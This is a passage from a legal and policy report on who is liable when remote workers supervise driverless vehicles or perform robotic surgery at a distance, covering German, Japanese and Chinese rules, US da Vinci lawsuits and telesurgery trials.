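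The Act also leaves open whether a vehicle may ask a factual question and then choose its own response. A company might argue that an answer about a bus is neither a release nor an instruction to perform a manoeuvre. If regulators accepted that argument, the company could avoid much of the protection by rewording its prompts. Regulators should treat any answer that sets a stationary vehicle moving as a release.

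### The keeper pays first

German law makes the vehicle's keeper strictly liable for injuries and damage that its operation causes. The keeper is the person or company that uses the vehicle on its own account and bears its running costs, normally the robotaxi or shuttle company. The only general defence is force majeure, an extraordinary external event such as a natural disaster. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that technical defects and software errors normally do not count as force majeure.

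If the supervisor releases the Hamburg shuttle and it hits an oncoming cyclist, the cyclist can claim directly from the keeper's insurer without proving that the supervisor was careless or the software defective. A court may reduce the payment if the cyclist was partly at fault, for example by riding without lights in the dark. A cyclist under ten would not lose compensation for carelessness, because German law does not hold children that young responsible for such mistakes in motor traffic.

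This strict liability is capped at €10 million per accident for death and injury caused by automated or autonomous driving, twice the ordinary limit. That would be enough for almost any single victim, but total losses could exceed the cap if a vehicle drove into a crowd. Victims would then have to prove somebody's negligence to recover the rest, since the cap does not apply to ordinary negligence claims.

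A human driver is also liable, because the law presumes fault unless the driver proves that he or she took proper care. The technical supervisor does not count as a driver for this purpose, so a claimant who sues the supervisor must prove a careless breach of duty, as in any other negligence claim.

This distinction is fair because a supervisor has not been watching the road and may have only a few seconds of video to go on. The cyclist loses very little by it, since the keeper pays anyway. The keeper must also buy liability insurance that covers the supervisor (Library of Congress, 2021), so a supervisor who loses a lawsuit should rarely have to pay personally.

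The harder dispute comes when the insurer later tries to recover its money from the manufacturer. The German parliament's research services (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) report that such claims often fail because insurers cannot prove a specific fault in complex software and have limited access to the data. A new EU directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, expressly treats software as a product and makes proof easier in technically complex cases. Until insurers win more of these claims, manufacturers will face less financial pressure than keepers, even though manufacturers often control the design of the software and the supervisor's screen.

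The Act gives claimants some useful evidence. Keepers must record when supervisors released manoeuvres, the commands and information sent to the vehicle, and the delay and bandwidth of the connection. An injured person can demand the data needed for a claim. The list of required data does not expressly include the picture the supervisor saw, which would often be the best evidence of whether the release was careless.

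German courts have had little opportunity to apply these detailed rules for remote supervision. As of April 27, 2026, no vehicle in the country held an operating permit for Level 4 driving, though Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz hoped to put robotaxis into service that year. Companies were testing such vehicles under separate permits, which require a technical supervisor to be on site and watch constantly.

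### Remote driving since December 2025

Germany reversed its ban on remote driving with a separate ordinance, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025). It took effect on December 1, 2025, and expires at the end of November 2030. It makes a person who steers from a control centre the vehicle's driver while they control it "or must control it", so someone who looks away from the screen when they should be steering is still the driver.

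| | Technical supervisor | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Release or specify manoeuvres, and switch the vehicle off | Steer, brake and accelerate |
| Vehicles at once | No fixed limit | One |
| Location | Not specified in the sections on supervisors | Germany |
| Qualification | Engineering degree or technician's certificate, manufacturer's training, driving licence | Aged 21 or over, licence held for three years, company training |
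| Fault in a civil claim | The victim must prove it | The driver must disprove it |
| Keeper's strict liability | Yes | Yes |

A victim of remote driving therefore has much the same protection as a victim of autonomous driving. In Britain, by contrast, the rule that the insurer pays first stops applying when a remote driver takes control. Germany's liability cap is probably lower than for autonomous driving, at the ordinary €5 million, if a person was steering an ordinary car and no automated function caused the accident.

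The keeper must employ its remote drivers directly, so it cannot obtain them through a staffing firm and then dispute which business controlled their work. The requirement also makes the keeper responsible for their training, working hours and regular assessment. Under general German law, an employer can avoid liability for an employee's wrong by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully. The keeper cannot use this defence against its strict liability for road accidents, which applies up to the cap.

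### A speed limit that depends on the connection

The ordinance limits total latency to 0.2 seconds unless the company takes extra precautions. The total is the time between a camera capturing an image and the complete image appearing on the driver's screen, plus the time a command takes to reach the steering or brakes. Neither California nor Markey's inquiry into US companies identified a numerical limit.

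The main precaution is to slow down. When the delay exceeds 0.2 seconds, the system must warn the driver and calculate a speed at which the car would travel no further during the delay than it previously would have in 0.2 seconds:

adapted speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ measured delay in seconds

At 50 km/h, a car covers 2.78 metres in 0.2 seconds. If the delay rises to 0.25 seconds, the adapted speed is 40 km/h. If the delay is still 0.25 seconds at that speed, the system recalculates from 40 km/h and the adapted speed falls to 32 km/h. A connection that stays slow gradually brings the car towards walking pace. The driver has to reach each new speed safely in the traffic conditions, so the system does not simply apply the brakes.

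This is a good way to regulate latency because the danger depends on speed as well as delay. It also gives the remote driver a clear instruction. A driver who saw only "250 milliseconds" on a screen would have to work out what that meant for a cyclist 20 metres ahead.

The workstation must show the current delay, the estimated stopping distance and the car's path. For cars and light vans, the forward view must be at least 210 degrees wide. The driver must hear sounds from around the vehicle and cannot turn them off. Before each shift, the driver takes a breath test for alcohol, and the workstation then monitors whether the driver is present and attentive. The vehicle must stop safely if the driver leaves or ignores warnings to pay attention. Remote driving may not exceed 80 km/h.

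These rules cover information, skill and authority thoroughly, and they do more than most to protect the driver's time to react. They also address the risk that a capable person may be tired, drunk or distracted, which the four conditions of oversight don't cover.

The British hire car's connection froze near a crossing, and its software waited two seconds before braking. The German ordinance would require the car to detect the lost connection and stop on its own without endangering others, but it does not specify how many seconds this may take. The car would also need a separate emergency braking system, which might have stopped it for the pedestrian. If the car still hit him, the keeper's insurer would pay. The driver would have to rebut the presumption of fault, and the connection data should help her do so. The ordinance gives her no criminal defence like the one proposed in Britain.

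The keeper must store the connection data for the entire remote drive, along with the driver's identity. For accidents, near misses and technical failures, it must keep the other data from ten seconds before the event to ten seconds after it and send them immediately to the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, the federal vehicle authority. The longer connection record would show whether the link had failed earlier in the trip.

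Vay, a Berlin company, is likely to use these rules. Its remote drivers would bring a rental car to the customer's door, and the customer would then drive it normally. *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads*, from heise online, describes this as a service that the ordinance will make possible. Even with the ordinance in force, each vehicle needs an operating permit and the local authority must approve the area. Each keeper must also pay for independent research into the effects on traffic and on the drivers, and deliver a final report after three years. Lawmakers should therefore have some evidence before they decide whether to renew the ordinance in 2030.

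### Japan's supervisor and the Eiheiji bicycle

Japan amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless services from April 2023. A company needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission and must appoint a "specified automated operation supervisor", who works either in the vehicle or at a remote monitoring station. The supervisor does not need a driving licence, because the law does not treat the job as driving. Remote supervisors must check that the monitoring equipment works and end the automated trip if it does not. After an accident, they must alert the emergency services and send somebody to the scene.

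The first permitted service ran in Eiheiji, Fukui Prefecture. Small electric carts carried passengers along a former railway line at up to 12 km/h, and one remote supervisor oversaw three of them. On October 29, 2023, a cart carrying passengers hit an unattended bicycle at the side of the path. Nobody was hurt. The operator suspended the service, and investigators found that the cart's image-recognition software had not been trained on enough images of bicycles like that one. The service resumed in March 2024 after engineers improved the software.

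A supervisor watching only that cart might have prevented the collision. At 12 km/h the cart covered about 3.3 metres a second, so a supervisor who noticed the bicycle from 20 metres away would have had six seconds to stop the cart. But the supervisor was overseeing three carts and was not legally responsible for steering them around obstacles. Correcting the software was the better remedy because it protected all the carts on later trips.

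If the cart had injured a cyclist, Japanese law would have held the service's operator liable unless it could prove, among other things, that it had taken proper care and that the vehicle had no defect. The software's failure to recognise a bicycle would have made this very difficult to prove. The rule covers only death and injury, so the owner of a damaged bicycle has to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability, and such a claim is hardly worth bringing for minor damage.

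### Chinese staffing ratios and Shenzhen's liability rule

In December 2023, China's Ministry of Transport issued trial guidelines that allowed fully autonomous taxis to operate with remote safety staff instead of a person on board if the city government agreed and the taxis stayed within a designated area. The company needed at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles.

A ratio of staff to cars is easy to enforce because an inspector can count both. It also prevents the most obvious form of nominal oversight, which is putting one employee in charge of hundreds of vehicles. But it does not ensure that the officer has a clear picture or a working stop button. The right ratio also depends on the task, as the debate over California's staffing bill showed.

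Liability in China depends partly on local rules. Shenzhen's regulation on automated vehicles took effect in August 2022. If a fully autonomous vehicle with no driver is responsible for an accident, its owner or manager must pay compensation. The owner or manager can then recover the money from the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the accident.

Like Germany's rule, the Shenzhen rule lets a victim claim from the business that runs the vehicle before anyone settles whether the software was defective. However, it applies only if the vehicle was responsible for the accident, whereas a German keeper is liable even if the vehicle operated correctly. The victim does not have to identify the remote worker in either place. A company that pays can still discipline a careless safety officer, but it has more to gain from finding out why the officer missed the danger, because it will also have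 to pay for the next accident.

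## Robotic surgery lawsuits and surgery at a distance

A surgeon at a robot's console has far more control than the supervisor of a driverless taxi. The surgeon directs every movement, attends to one patient and can stop at any time. The console is also usually in the same room as the patient, so a surgeon is present if the robot breaks down. American courts developed their rules on surgical robots for this arrangement, and lawyers will have to start from those rules when the console is in another city.

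The main cases concern the da Vinci, a robot made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. The surgeon watches a magnified picture of the inside of the patient's body and controls instruments inserted through small cuts.

### A robot that stopped during an operation

Roland Mracek had his prostate removed at Bryn Mawr Hospital in Pennsylvania in June 2005. His surgeon had told him that the da Vinci robot would minimise the risk of erectile dysfunction. Partway through the operation, the robot began to display error messages. The team restarted it several times and telephoned technical support, and a company representative came into the operating room to help, but nobody could make it work. Setting up ordinary keyhole equipment took about 45 minutes, and the surgeon used it to finish the operation. A week later Mracek was back in hospital with heavy bleeding. He also developed erectile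 dysfunction and lasting pain.

Mracek sued Intuitive and lost without a trial. Kelly (2009), in *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, ruled that jurors needed an expert's help to decide whether such a complex machine was defective, and Mracek had no expert report. The judge compared an earlier case about a chicken-cutting machine, whose exposed blades jurors could see needed a guard, with one about a truck bumper, whose design they could not judge just by looking at it.

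Mracek also relied on Pennsylvania's "malfunction theory". It lets plaintiffs who don't know why a product failed ask a jury to infer a defect from the failure itself, if they rule out misuse and other reasonable causes. Mracek thought a robot that shut down during surgery was an obvious example. But his surgeon's report only described the failure, and Kelly found that Mracek had not ruled out other explanations.

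The deciding issue on appeal was whether the robot's failure had caused Mracek's injuries, and Barry (2010), in *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, found no evidence that it had. Erectile dysfunction is a common result of prostate removal even when the equipment works, and Mracek's own urologist had described the operation as "very successful".

The decision was probably right on that evidence, but it shows how much a patient has to prove. Mracek was unconscious when the robot failed, and Intuitive knew much more than he did about how it worked. He needed one expert to explain the error messages and another to explain how a 45-minute delay affects a patient.

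In a 2025 case about a pistol, the same appeals court took a more generous view of jurors. Bibas (2025) began the opinion, "Do not underestimate jurors." The court held that a claimant needs an expert only if the jury would otherwise have to speculate, according to *Slatowski v. Sig Sauer, Inc*, a summary by the law firm Marshall Dennehey. Even under that rule, Mracek's claim would have failed without an expert, because jurors do not know from ordinary experience whether a delay in prostate surgery causes erectile dysfunction.

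### A warning to the surgeon but not the hospital

Fred Taylor's robot worked. His family's case against Intuitive was about whom the company should have warned of its risks.

In September 2008, Dr Scott Bildsten used a da Vinci robot to remove Taylor's prostate at Harrison Medical Center in Washington State. Bildsten had performed at least 80 of these operations by open surgery but only two with the robot, both under supervision. Taylor's operation was his first with the robot without a supervisor.

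Intuitive advised new users to start with simple cases. It also gave surgeons three warnings that mattered here, and Taylor's operation went against all of them:

| Intuitive's advice | Taylor's operation |
|---|---|
| Choose patients with a body mass index below 30 | His was 39 |
| Avoid patients who have had lower abdominal surgery | He had had three such operations |
| Tilt the patient steeply, head down | Bildsten did not, because of Taylor's weight |

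The operation tore Taylor's rectum. His lungs and kidneys failed for a time, he needed a colostomy bag, and he could no longer walk without help. He died about four years later. The surgeon, his practice and the hospital settled, which left Intuitive as the only defendant. The jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning Bildsten. The family appealed because the judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital.

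Intuitive's defence relied on the learned intermediary doctrine. A manufacturer must normally warn the people its product may harm. With prescription drugs and many medical devices, it can warn the doctor instead, who knows the product and the patient and can decide which risks matter. The doctor must then pass on the warning and use the product sensibly. A patient who was never told about a risk can sue the doctor, but usually not a manufacturer that warned the doctor properly.

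This is reasonable for most warnings, since few patients would read or understand a robot's manual. It works less well when the warning concerns the surgeon's own inexperience. Bildsten knew that Taylor "was not an optimal candidate" and operated anyway, so someone else needed the same information and the authority to stop him.

In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, Owens (2017) wrote for the majority of Washington's Supreme Court that the doctrine covers only the duty to warn patients. State law requires manufacturers to supply warnings "with the product", and the hospital, Harrison, had bought the product. Harrison also decided which surgeons could use it, and approved them after two supervised operations. Of two other hospitals in the state, one required three and the other four. Experts testified that surgeons need 150 to 250 operations to become confident with the robot. Owens added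 that an aircraft manufacturer would not give its manual only to the pilots, because the airline needs a copy too.

The court ordered a new trial and held that strict liability, not negligence, applies to inadequate warnings about such devices. Many courts exempt "unavoidably unsafe" medical products from strict liability because the products are useful despite their dangers, but Owens reasoned that a manufacturer qualifies for this exemption only if it gave proper warnings.

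The Washington Legal Foundation (2017), which criticised the ruling, quoted the dissenting judge's argument that Taylor had "no claim to enforce a duty owed to another". The foundation also objected that the majority had not explained how a warning to the hospital would have helped Taylor. Plausibly, Harrison might have required more supervised operations or restricted new users to thin patients. But the family would have to prove that Harrison would have done so, and a hospital satisfied with two supervised operations might have ignored the warning. The state's hospital association supported Intuitive. It argued that hospitals are not best placed to choose a patient's procedure, and a hospital that receives a warning may also have to answer for ignoring it.

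The decision did not excuse the surgeon. On retrial, Intuitive could still argue that Bildsten's negligence was a "superseding cause", an independent event that would relieve the company of liability. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers the ruling an outlier that other states are unlikely to follow. The court's reasoning about hospitals is still persuasive, because a hospital can insist on more training before a surgeon's first patient, much as US Customs and Border Protection could have insisted on an instructor at Nogales.

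### From New York to Strasbourg

In September 2001, Jacques Marescaux and his colleagues in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg over a dedicated fibre-optic link. *Telesurgery*, from Marescaux's surgical institute IRCAD, calls this the "Lindbergh Operation". The delay averaged about 155 milliseconds, and a team in Strasbourg stood ready to take over.

Few hospitals followed, partly because such links were expensive. Surgeons have now performed more than 500 remote robotic operations worldwide, according to Fong, Raptis and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery*, the result of an international conference of surgeons, engineers and hospital managers. They found no reported deaths. These are some of the larger series, with the Strasbourg operation for comparison:

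| Operations | Remote cases | Distance | Conversions to another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York to Strasbourg, 2001 | 1 | Across the Atlantic | 0 |
| Baltimore to Rome, published 2003 | 17, of which 5 were "not possible" | 9,230 km | 2 |
| Hamilton to North Bay, Canada, published 2005 | 21 | 400 km | 0 |
| Kidney removals from Qingdao, China, published 2023 | 29 | 187 km (median) | 0 |
| Randomised trial in China, 2023–24 | 32 | 1,000–2,800 km | 0 |

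The best evidence comes from the trial in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 72 patients at five Chinese hospitals to remote or local robotic surgery for prostate cancer or a kidney tumour. Nine withdrew, leaving 32 who had remote surgery and 31 who had local surgery. (Fong and colleagues' table wrongly lists all 72 as remote cases.) The average round-trip network delay was between 20 and 48 milliseconds, depending on the route. No remote operation had to switch to the local surgeon. The only failure was in the local group, where equipment crushed a cable before surgery and delayed the operation by three days.

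Thirty-two operations are too few to show that failures are rare. If the true rate of switching were 9 percent, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 32 cases. The conditions were also favourable. Every surgeon had performed more than 500 robotic operations, patients could not have a body mass index above 30, and a second console stood in the operating room for a local surgeon. The results support remote surgery with strong local backup, but they don't show what would happen at a small hospital without it.

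*Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* reports a smaller series of five operations that better shows what can go wrong. In the first, a cable fault forced the team to convert, but the patient was not harmed. In the fourth, the power failed briefly at the patient's hospital, but a backup supply kept the robot and the connection running. The paper also reports that delay and lost data never triggered a conversion, so the cable and the power supply caused more trouble than the long-distance link.

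China's medical products regulator has approved a system for remote surgery. *A proposed ethical framework for informed consent in elective robotic telesurgery* (Frenkel, Moschovas and colleagues, 2026) reports that surgeons elsewhere were performing remote surgery only in clinical trials as of March 2026. That month, The London Clinic (2026) announced that a surgeon in London had operated on a patient 2,400 km away in Gibraltar. ERUS reported that at a European urology meeting it organised, a surgeon in London removed the prostate of a patient in Aalst, Belgium, while a named backup surgeon stood in the Belgian operating theatre.

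Japan permits a remote surgeon to share an operation with a local one, but it requires a surgeon at the patient's hospital. Mori, Hirano and colleagues (2026) set out these rules for the Japan Surgical Society in *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery, 2nd Edition*. The guidelines limit the extra delay from the network and data processing to 100 milliseconds. Fong and colleagues recommend a total delay below 300 milliseconds, and ideally below 200. The two limits are hard to compare because the total includes the robot's own delay and the Japanese figure does not.

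### Two surgeons and two hospitals

Remote surgery adds at least a second hospital and a network company to the usual list of people a patient might sue.

| Party | What it controls | Likely ground for a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Remote surgeon | The instruments, while the link works | Careless surgery, or continuing over a poor link |
| Bedside surgeon | The patient's care and the decision to take over | Taking over too late or without the necessary skill |
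| Patient's hospital | Local staff, equipment and emergency plans | Its own negligence, and vicarious liability for employees |
| Remote surgeon's hospital | The console, and the remote surgeon's training | The same |
| Robot maker | Alarms, warnings and what the robot does when the signal fails | Product liability |
| Network provider | The reliability of the link | Negligence, or breach of its contract with the hospitals |

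The learned intermediary doctrine becomes harder to apply when two surgeons are involved. The remote surgeon needs to know how delay affects the instruments, and the bedside surgeon needs to know how to detach the robot in an emergency. A manufacturer that warned only one of them might not have warned the surgeon who needed the information. Under the Washington ruling, the manufacturer would also have to warn each hospital that bought part of the system.

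Guidelines by Mori and colleagues make the local surgeon and the head of the local hospital responsible for the outcome of a shared operation unless they and the remote side agree otherwise. Before each operation, the two sides must discuss whether to share responsibility and record what they decide in writing. The default rule gives the patient an obvious person to approach, and the local surgeon will be there for the aftercare. But it seems unfair to hold the local side responsible if a remote surgeon carelessly cuts an artery. The guidelines do not bind a court, and the patient could still sue the remote surgeon.

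Two international groups prefer shared responsibility. Patel, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *International multispecialty consensus statement and expert opinion of best practices in telesurgery*, used a Delphi process, in which experts vote on proposals over several rounds. As Frenkel and colleagues summarise the statement, everyone involved should define their shared responsibility and liability and explain it to the patient. Those involved include both surgical teams and hospitals, the robot maker and the telecommunications company.

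The 2026 recommendations are narrower. They would have "all members of the team" share liability, and they list those members as the surgeons, nurses, technicians and anaesthetists. This recommendation does not mention the manufacturer or the network provider. Fong and colleagues include employees of several companies that make surgical robots, though that doesn't prove the companies influenced the wording.

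The experts also agreed less about liability than about almost anything else. The recommendation received 76 percent of their votes, although the conference's rules required 80 percent. A separate jury of ten people without expertise in remote surgery then approved it unanimously, and the final list includes it as a "strong" recommendation based on low-quality evidence.

Taken literally, it is a bad rule, because a nurse who did everything correctly should not share liability for a surgeon's mistake, and would not under ordinary negligence law. It makes more sense as advice to decide in advance who will do what. The second half of the recommendation is better, because it would allow remote surgeons to be liable for directing an operation even when they don't control the instruments. A surgeon who tells a colleague where to cut can cause as much harm as one who makes the cut, just as a remote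 assistant can cause a crash without steering.

### The duty to take over

Both sets of medical guidelines rely on the surgeon at the patient's hospital. Mori and colleagues require the local team to be able to finish the operation without the remote surgeon. If continuing becomes unsafe, the local surgeon or staff must decide whether to stop, so they don't have to wait for permission from a remote surgeon they may no longer be able to reach. The robot must also record each transfer of control.

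Fong and colleagues require a local surgeon who can perform the procedure "or hemorrhage control". This wording would allow a surgeon who can stop the bleeding but cannot complete the cancer operation. The patient would then survive the emergency but might need another operation or a transfer to a larger hospital.

The main purpose of remote surgery is to bring expertise to places that lack it, but it is safest where the local surgeon could have done the operation anyway. Kusterbeck's article on the ethics of remote surgery describes the local team as unable to perform the procedure alone, and patients may reasonably ask whether they are in good hands if something goes wrong. A hospital that wants remote surgery because it has no kidney surgeon should at least have someone who can open the abdomen and clamp an artery.

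A surgeon who agrees to stand by owes the patient a duty of care even if the plan is for the remote surgeon to do all the work. Whether the standby surgeon breached that duty will depend on what the alarms showed, how far away they were and how quickly a careful colleague would have acted.

### Licences, foreign courts and consent

A surgeon generally needs a licence to practise where the patient is. American states usually apply this rule to telemedicine, so a surgeon in Ohio who operates remotely on a patient in Kentucky would normally need permission to practise in Kentucky. *Telemedicine Applications in the Era of COVID-19* warns that a doctor who works outside the area covered by a licence may be acting illegally. Operating without the required licence could lead to discipline or give an insurer a reason to refuse to pay, but it does not prove that the surgery was careless.

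*Telemedicine Applications in the Era of COVID-19* also raises the question of which country's law should apply when a surgeon in one country injures a patient in another. Courts often apply the law of the place where the injury happened, usually the patient's hospital. In the European Union this is the normal starting point for injury claims, but a separate EU directive treats telemedicine as taking place where the provider is established. A Belgian surgeon operating on a patient in France might therefore be subject to Belgian rules on professional practice and French rules on compensation. It is unclear whether the directive's concept of telemedicine covers an operation that also needs a team beside the patient.

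The patient would usually prefer to sue at home. A local court can often hear a claim against a foreign surgeon who chose to operate there, but collecting damages may require help from a court in the surgeon's country, which is another reason to sue the local hospital first. The hospitals can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing on insurance and on which court will settle disputes between them.

The patient must consent to the remote arrangement as well as the surgery. Fong and colleagues recommend telling patients who is responsible for what, how the network might fail, what would happen if it did, and what the alternatives are. Frenkel and colleagues compared four earlier guidelines and found that they differed on who should have this conversation. Most leave it to the local surgeon, but European urologists want the remote surgeon to meet the patient online beforehand.

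A patient who was not told about a network risk may have a separate claim. In many American states, the patient must show that the risk was important, that it caused the injury, and that a reasonable person would have refused the operation if told about it. Consent to the risk of a broken connection does not excuse a surgeon who responds carelessly when it breaks.

### Chinese law

China has the most experience with remote surgery, so its courts may well be the first to develop detailed rules. Under its Civil Code, a hospital must compensate a patient injured through the fault of the hospital or its staff, so patients normally claim against the hospital rather than the surgeon. If the surgeon and patient are at different hospitals, the court would still have to decide which hospital was at fault and how to divide the damages.

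If a defective medical device caused the injury, the patient can claim from either its manufacturer or the hospital, and a hospital that pays can then seek reimbursement from the manufacturer. A local hospital to claim against would have helped Mracek, but he would still have had to prove that a defect caused his injuries. A public mobile network probably isn't a medical device, so this rule may not help a patient injured by a failed connection.

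The Code also presumes that a hospital was at fault if it hides, destroys or falsifies medical records. This rule would be useful in remote surgery cases if courts treated network logs and records of who controlled the robot as part of the medical record.

*Navigating the legal complexities of telesurgery in China* (2024) examines how courts should apply the standard of a "reasonable doctor" and who should have to prove what. It concludes that current statutes do not divide the damage fairly and calls for better medical insurance and expert committees to oversee the technology. The reasonable doctor standard is difficult to apply because there are still few remote surgeons to compare a defendant with. A good surgeon in the operating room is an incomplete comparison because that surgeon would not have to decide whether a flickering picture was good enough to continue.

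There is no well-known court judgment, in China or elsewhere, on a malpractice claim over remote surgery. A local court may have decided one without attracting attention, and hospitals may have settled other claims privately. For now, lawyers have to reason from cases about ordinary malpractice, telemedicine, and robotic surgery in which the surgeon was in the same room as the patient.

### A link that fails during bleeding

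Suppose a surgeon 600 km away is removing a woman's diseased kidney when a large vein tears. The patient loses blood at 300 millilitres a minute. Moments later the connection fails. The hospital had rented lines from two companies, but both ran through the same trench, and a digger has cut them. The robot holds its arms still and sounds an alarm.

The bedside surgeon is seeing patients in a clinic elsewhere in the building. A nurse and an engineer spend two minutes trying to restore the connection before they call him.

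| Time since the link failed | What happens | Blood lost since then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | The nurse calls the bedside surgeon | 0.6 litres |
| 6 minutes | He reaches the operating room | 1.8 litres |
| 7 minutes | He stops the bleeding | 2.1 litres |

The patient survives, but the blood loss permanently damages her remaining kidney and she needs dialysis.

The remote surgeon may have a good defence. Veins sometimes tear even when the surgeon is careful, and after the link failed she could do no more than the British remote driver whose screen froze. Her defence would be weaker if the console had been warning of lost data for ten minutes and she had carried on towards the vein.

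The bedside surgeon could point out that he was where the 2026 recommendations by Fong and colleagues allowed him to be. They would require him in the room for the critical parts of a high-risk operation, defined as one with more than a 1.5 percent risk of major bleeding that requires a transfusion. One large study in their review found a transfusion rate of 0.3 percent for robotic kidney removal, so by that measure alone he needed only to be on site and available. But a court could ask whether a surgeon four minutes away was really available, and whether this patient's risk was higher than average.

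The patient's best claim is probably against her own hospital. It let the only surgeon who could take over leave to run a clinic during the operation, and it apparently had not taught the staff to call him before trying to fix the connection. Fong and colleagues recommend a joint emergency plan and drills that simulate communication failures for this situation. The remote surgeon's hospital might share the blame if it had agreed to a plan that did not say when to call for help.

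The claim still depends on causation. If the nurse had called immediately, the surgeon would have stopped the bleeding after five minutes, when the patient had lost 1.5 litres. If he had been in the room and needed one minute, she would have lost 0.3 litres. An expert who thought the kidney would have survived a loss of 1.5 litres could blame the two-minute delay, but one who thought it would still have failed would have to blame the decision to let the surgeon leave the room. If the kidney was already failing before the link broke, the two mistakes might have made no difference.

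A claim against the robot maker would be weak if the alarm was clear and the robot stopped as designed. It would be stronger if the screen showed only "reconnecting," giving everyone a reason to wait. The patient would probably need an expert to show that a better message was feasible and would have brought the surgeon sooner.

The network companies are also difficult targets. Fong and colleagues recommend a network that works 99.999 percent of the time, which sounds almost perfect but allows a little over five minutes of failure a year:

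0.00001 × 365 days × 24 hours × 60 minutes ≈ 5.3 minutes

A provider could meet that standard and still leave a patient without her surgeon for five minutes at the most critical point in an operation. The companies' contracts are with the hospitals and may limit the companies' liability. If one of the companies had promised a separate route, the hospitals could sue it for breach, but the patient might not be able to. The hospital also should have checked whether the two suppliers' lines shared a route, because one digger could then cut both.

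The patient would need the video, the network records, the robot's log of who was in control, and the time of the nurse's call. With these, the patient could establish most of what happened in those seven minutes. The surgeon's rota might be just as important, since it would show who had sent him to the clinic.

### When software makes the cut

In the operations described so far, a person directed the instruments throughout. Suppose instead that the remote surgeon marks a wound on the screen and approves a plan, and software then stitches the wound. If a stitch goes through a blood vessel, the surgeon's responsibility depends on whether a careful surgeon would have approved the plan and noticed the problem in time.

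If the needle moves at 10 millimetres a second, the surgeon takes half a second to react and the total delay is 0.2 seconds, the needle travels 7 millimetres before it stops, which is easily far enough to pierce a vessel. The surgeon would have authority to stop the robot but not enough time to use it, so supervision of that movement would be nominal.

The manufacturer would then become a more important defendant. It could rely on the learned intermediary doctrine and argue that it had told surgeons to watch the software closely. That argument would be strong if the surgeon had ignored a slow, visible error, but weak if the error happened too fast for anyone to act on the warning. The patient would still have to prove a defect, which Mracek's case suggests would be expensive.

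*Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot* reports interviews with clinicians and engineers about a robot for gynaecological procedures. One gynaecologist said a robot should never make critical decisions "without physician approval". This view is sensible, but approval protects the patient only if the surgeon can see what the software is about to do and has a real chance to reject it. A later section covers how jurors treat doctors who accept or overrule a computer's advice.

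In 2006 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided a case about Robodoc, a robot that followed a computer plan to mill a cavity by itself in a patient's thigh bone for an artificial hip. The patient suffered nerve damage. The court held that using a new method was not malpractice in itself, but that doctors had to warn patients that it might carry unknown risks. The patient lost because nerve damage was a known risk and the doctors had disclosed it. A hospital that offers autonomous stitching in Germany should therefore tell patients that it is new, even if the software has performed well in tests.

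Automation could also limit the harm when a link fails. If the robot had been able to find and clamp the torn vein by itself, the woman might have lost very little blood. Once such a function is reliable and affordable, a patient could argue that a remote surgery robot without it has a defective design. The manufacturer would also face liability if the robot clamped the wrong vessel while the surgeon's screen was frozen.

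## How liability rules change what operators see and control

A surgeon who supervises a stitching robot did not design its screen or stop button, and most of the remote workers in the earlier cases did not design their equipment either. Liability rules can still change that equipment because they affect the companies that design and buy it. Whether it improves depends on who pays for accidents and what the payer can change.

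### Who answers and who designs the job

| Case | Who answers in law | What the human sees | What the human can do | Who chose the interface and staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator B at Nogales | No court ruled; the NTSB blamed the pilot's conduct and the missing instructor, and listed failings by General Atomics and CBP | A frozen display, then one without engine data | Fly the aircraft and, by accident, stop its engine | General Atomics, under CBP's supervision |
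| Small drone under Part 107 | The remote pilot in command, and sometimes the company | The drone itself | Fly it, land it or refuse to launch | The drone's maker, and the pilot or employer |
| Drone fleet under the proposed Part 108 | The company and its operations supervisor | Probably a map with warnings | Give simple commands | The manufacturer and the company, subject to FAA acceptance |
| Waymo car in Austin | The driving system under traffic law, with tickets going to Waymo; civil liability is unsettled | Images from the car, after a prompt | Answer a question | Waymo |
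| Remote assistant in California | The company receives police notices; ordinary law governs damages | Feeds that the company describes to the DMV | Advise the car or stop it | The company, under DMV rules |
| Remote driver of an ordinary car in Britain | The driver, and the employer if the driver was negligent | Video, with no specific legal standard | Drive | The company, which needs no special licence |
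| Technical supervisor in Germany | The keeper pays first | A proposed manoeuvre and data about the scene | Approve or choose a manoeuvre, or switch the vehicle off | The keeper and the manufacturer |
| Remote driver in Germany | The keeper, and the driver unless he or she disproves fault | A view of at least 210 degrees and the current delay | Drive one vehicle at up to 80 km/h | The keeper, within limits set by the ordinance |
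| Cart supervisor in Eiheiji | The service's operator, for injuries, unless it disproves fault and defect | Three carts | End the automated trip | The service's operator |
| Remote surgery | Surgeons and hospitals for carelessness, the robot's maker for defects | Magnified video | Operate while the link works | The maker and the hospitals |

Only a Part 107 pilot who works alone is likely to have chosen both the machine and the workload. For nearly all other operators, a company chooses the screen and the number of machines they handle. The party that makes these choices isn't always the one held responsible. A British remote driver is responsible for the whole car but may have only a poor view of the road, while a German keeper pays for accidents and also buys the workstation. The German arrangement is more likely to improve the driver's view, for reasons economists worked out long before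 remote driving existed.

### Who can afford to be liable

Liability gives people a reason to prevent accidents only if they are able to prevent them and to pay damages. For example, a remote assistant who faces liability can spend longer examining an image, but has no power to buy a faster network.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed what happens when the responsible person cannot pay in full. Somebody with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment exactly like a $30,000 one, since $30,000 is all there is to lose. In Shavell's model, the best level of care is the one that minimises

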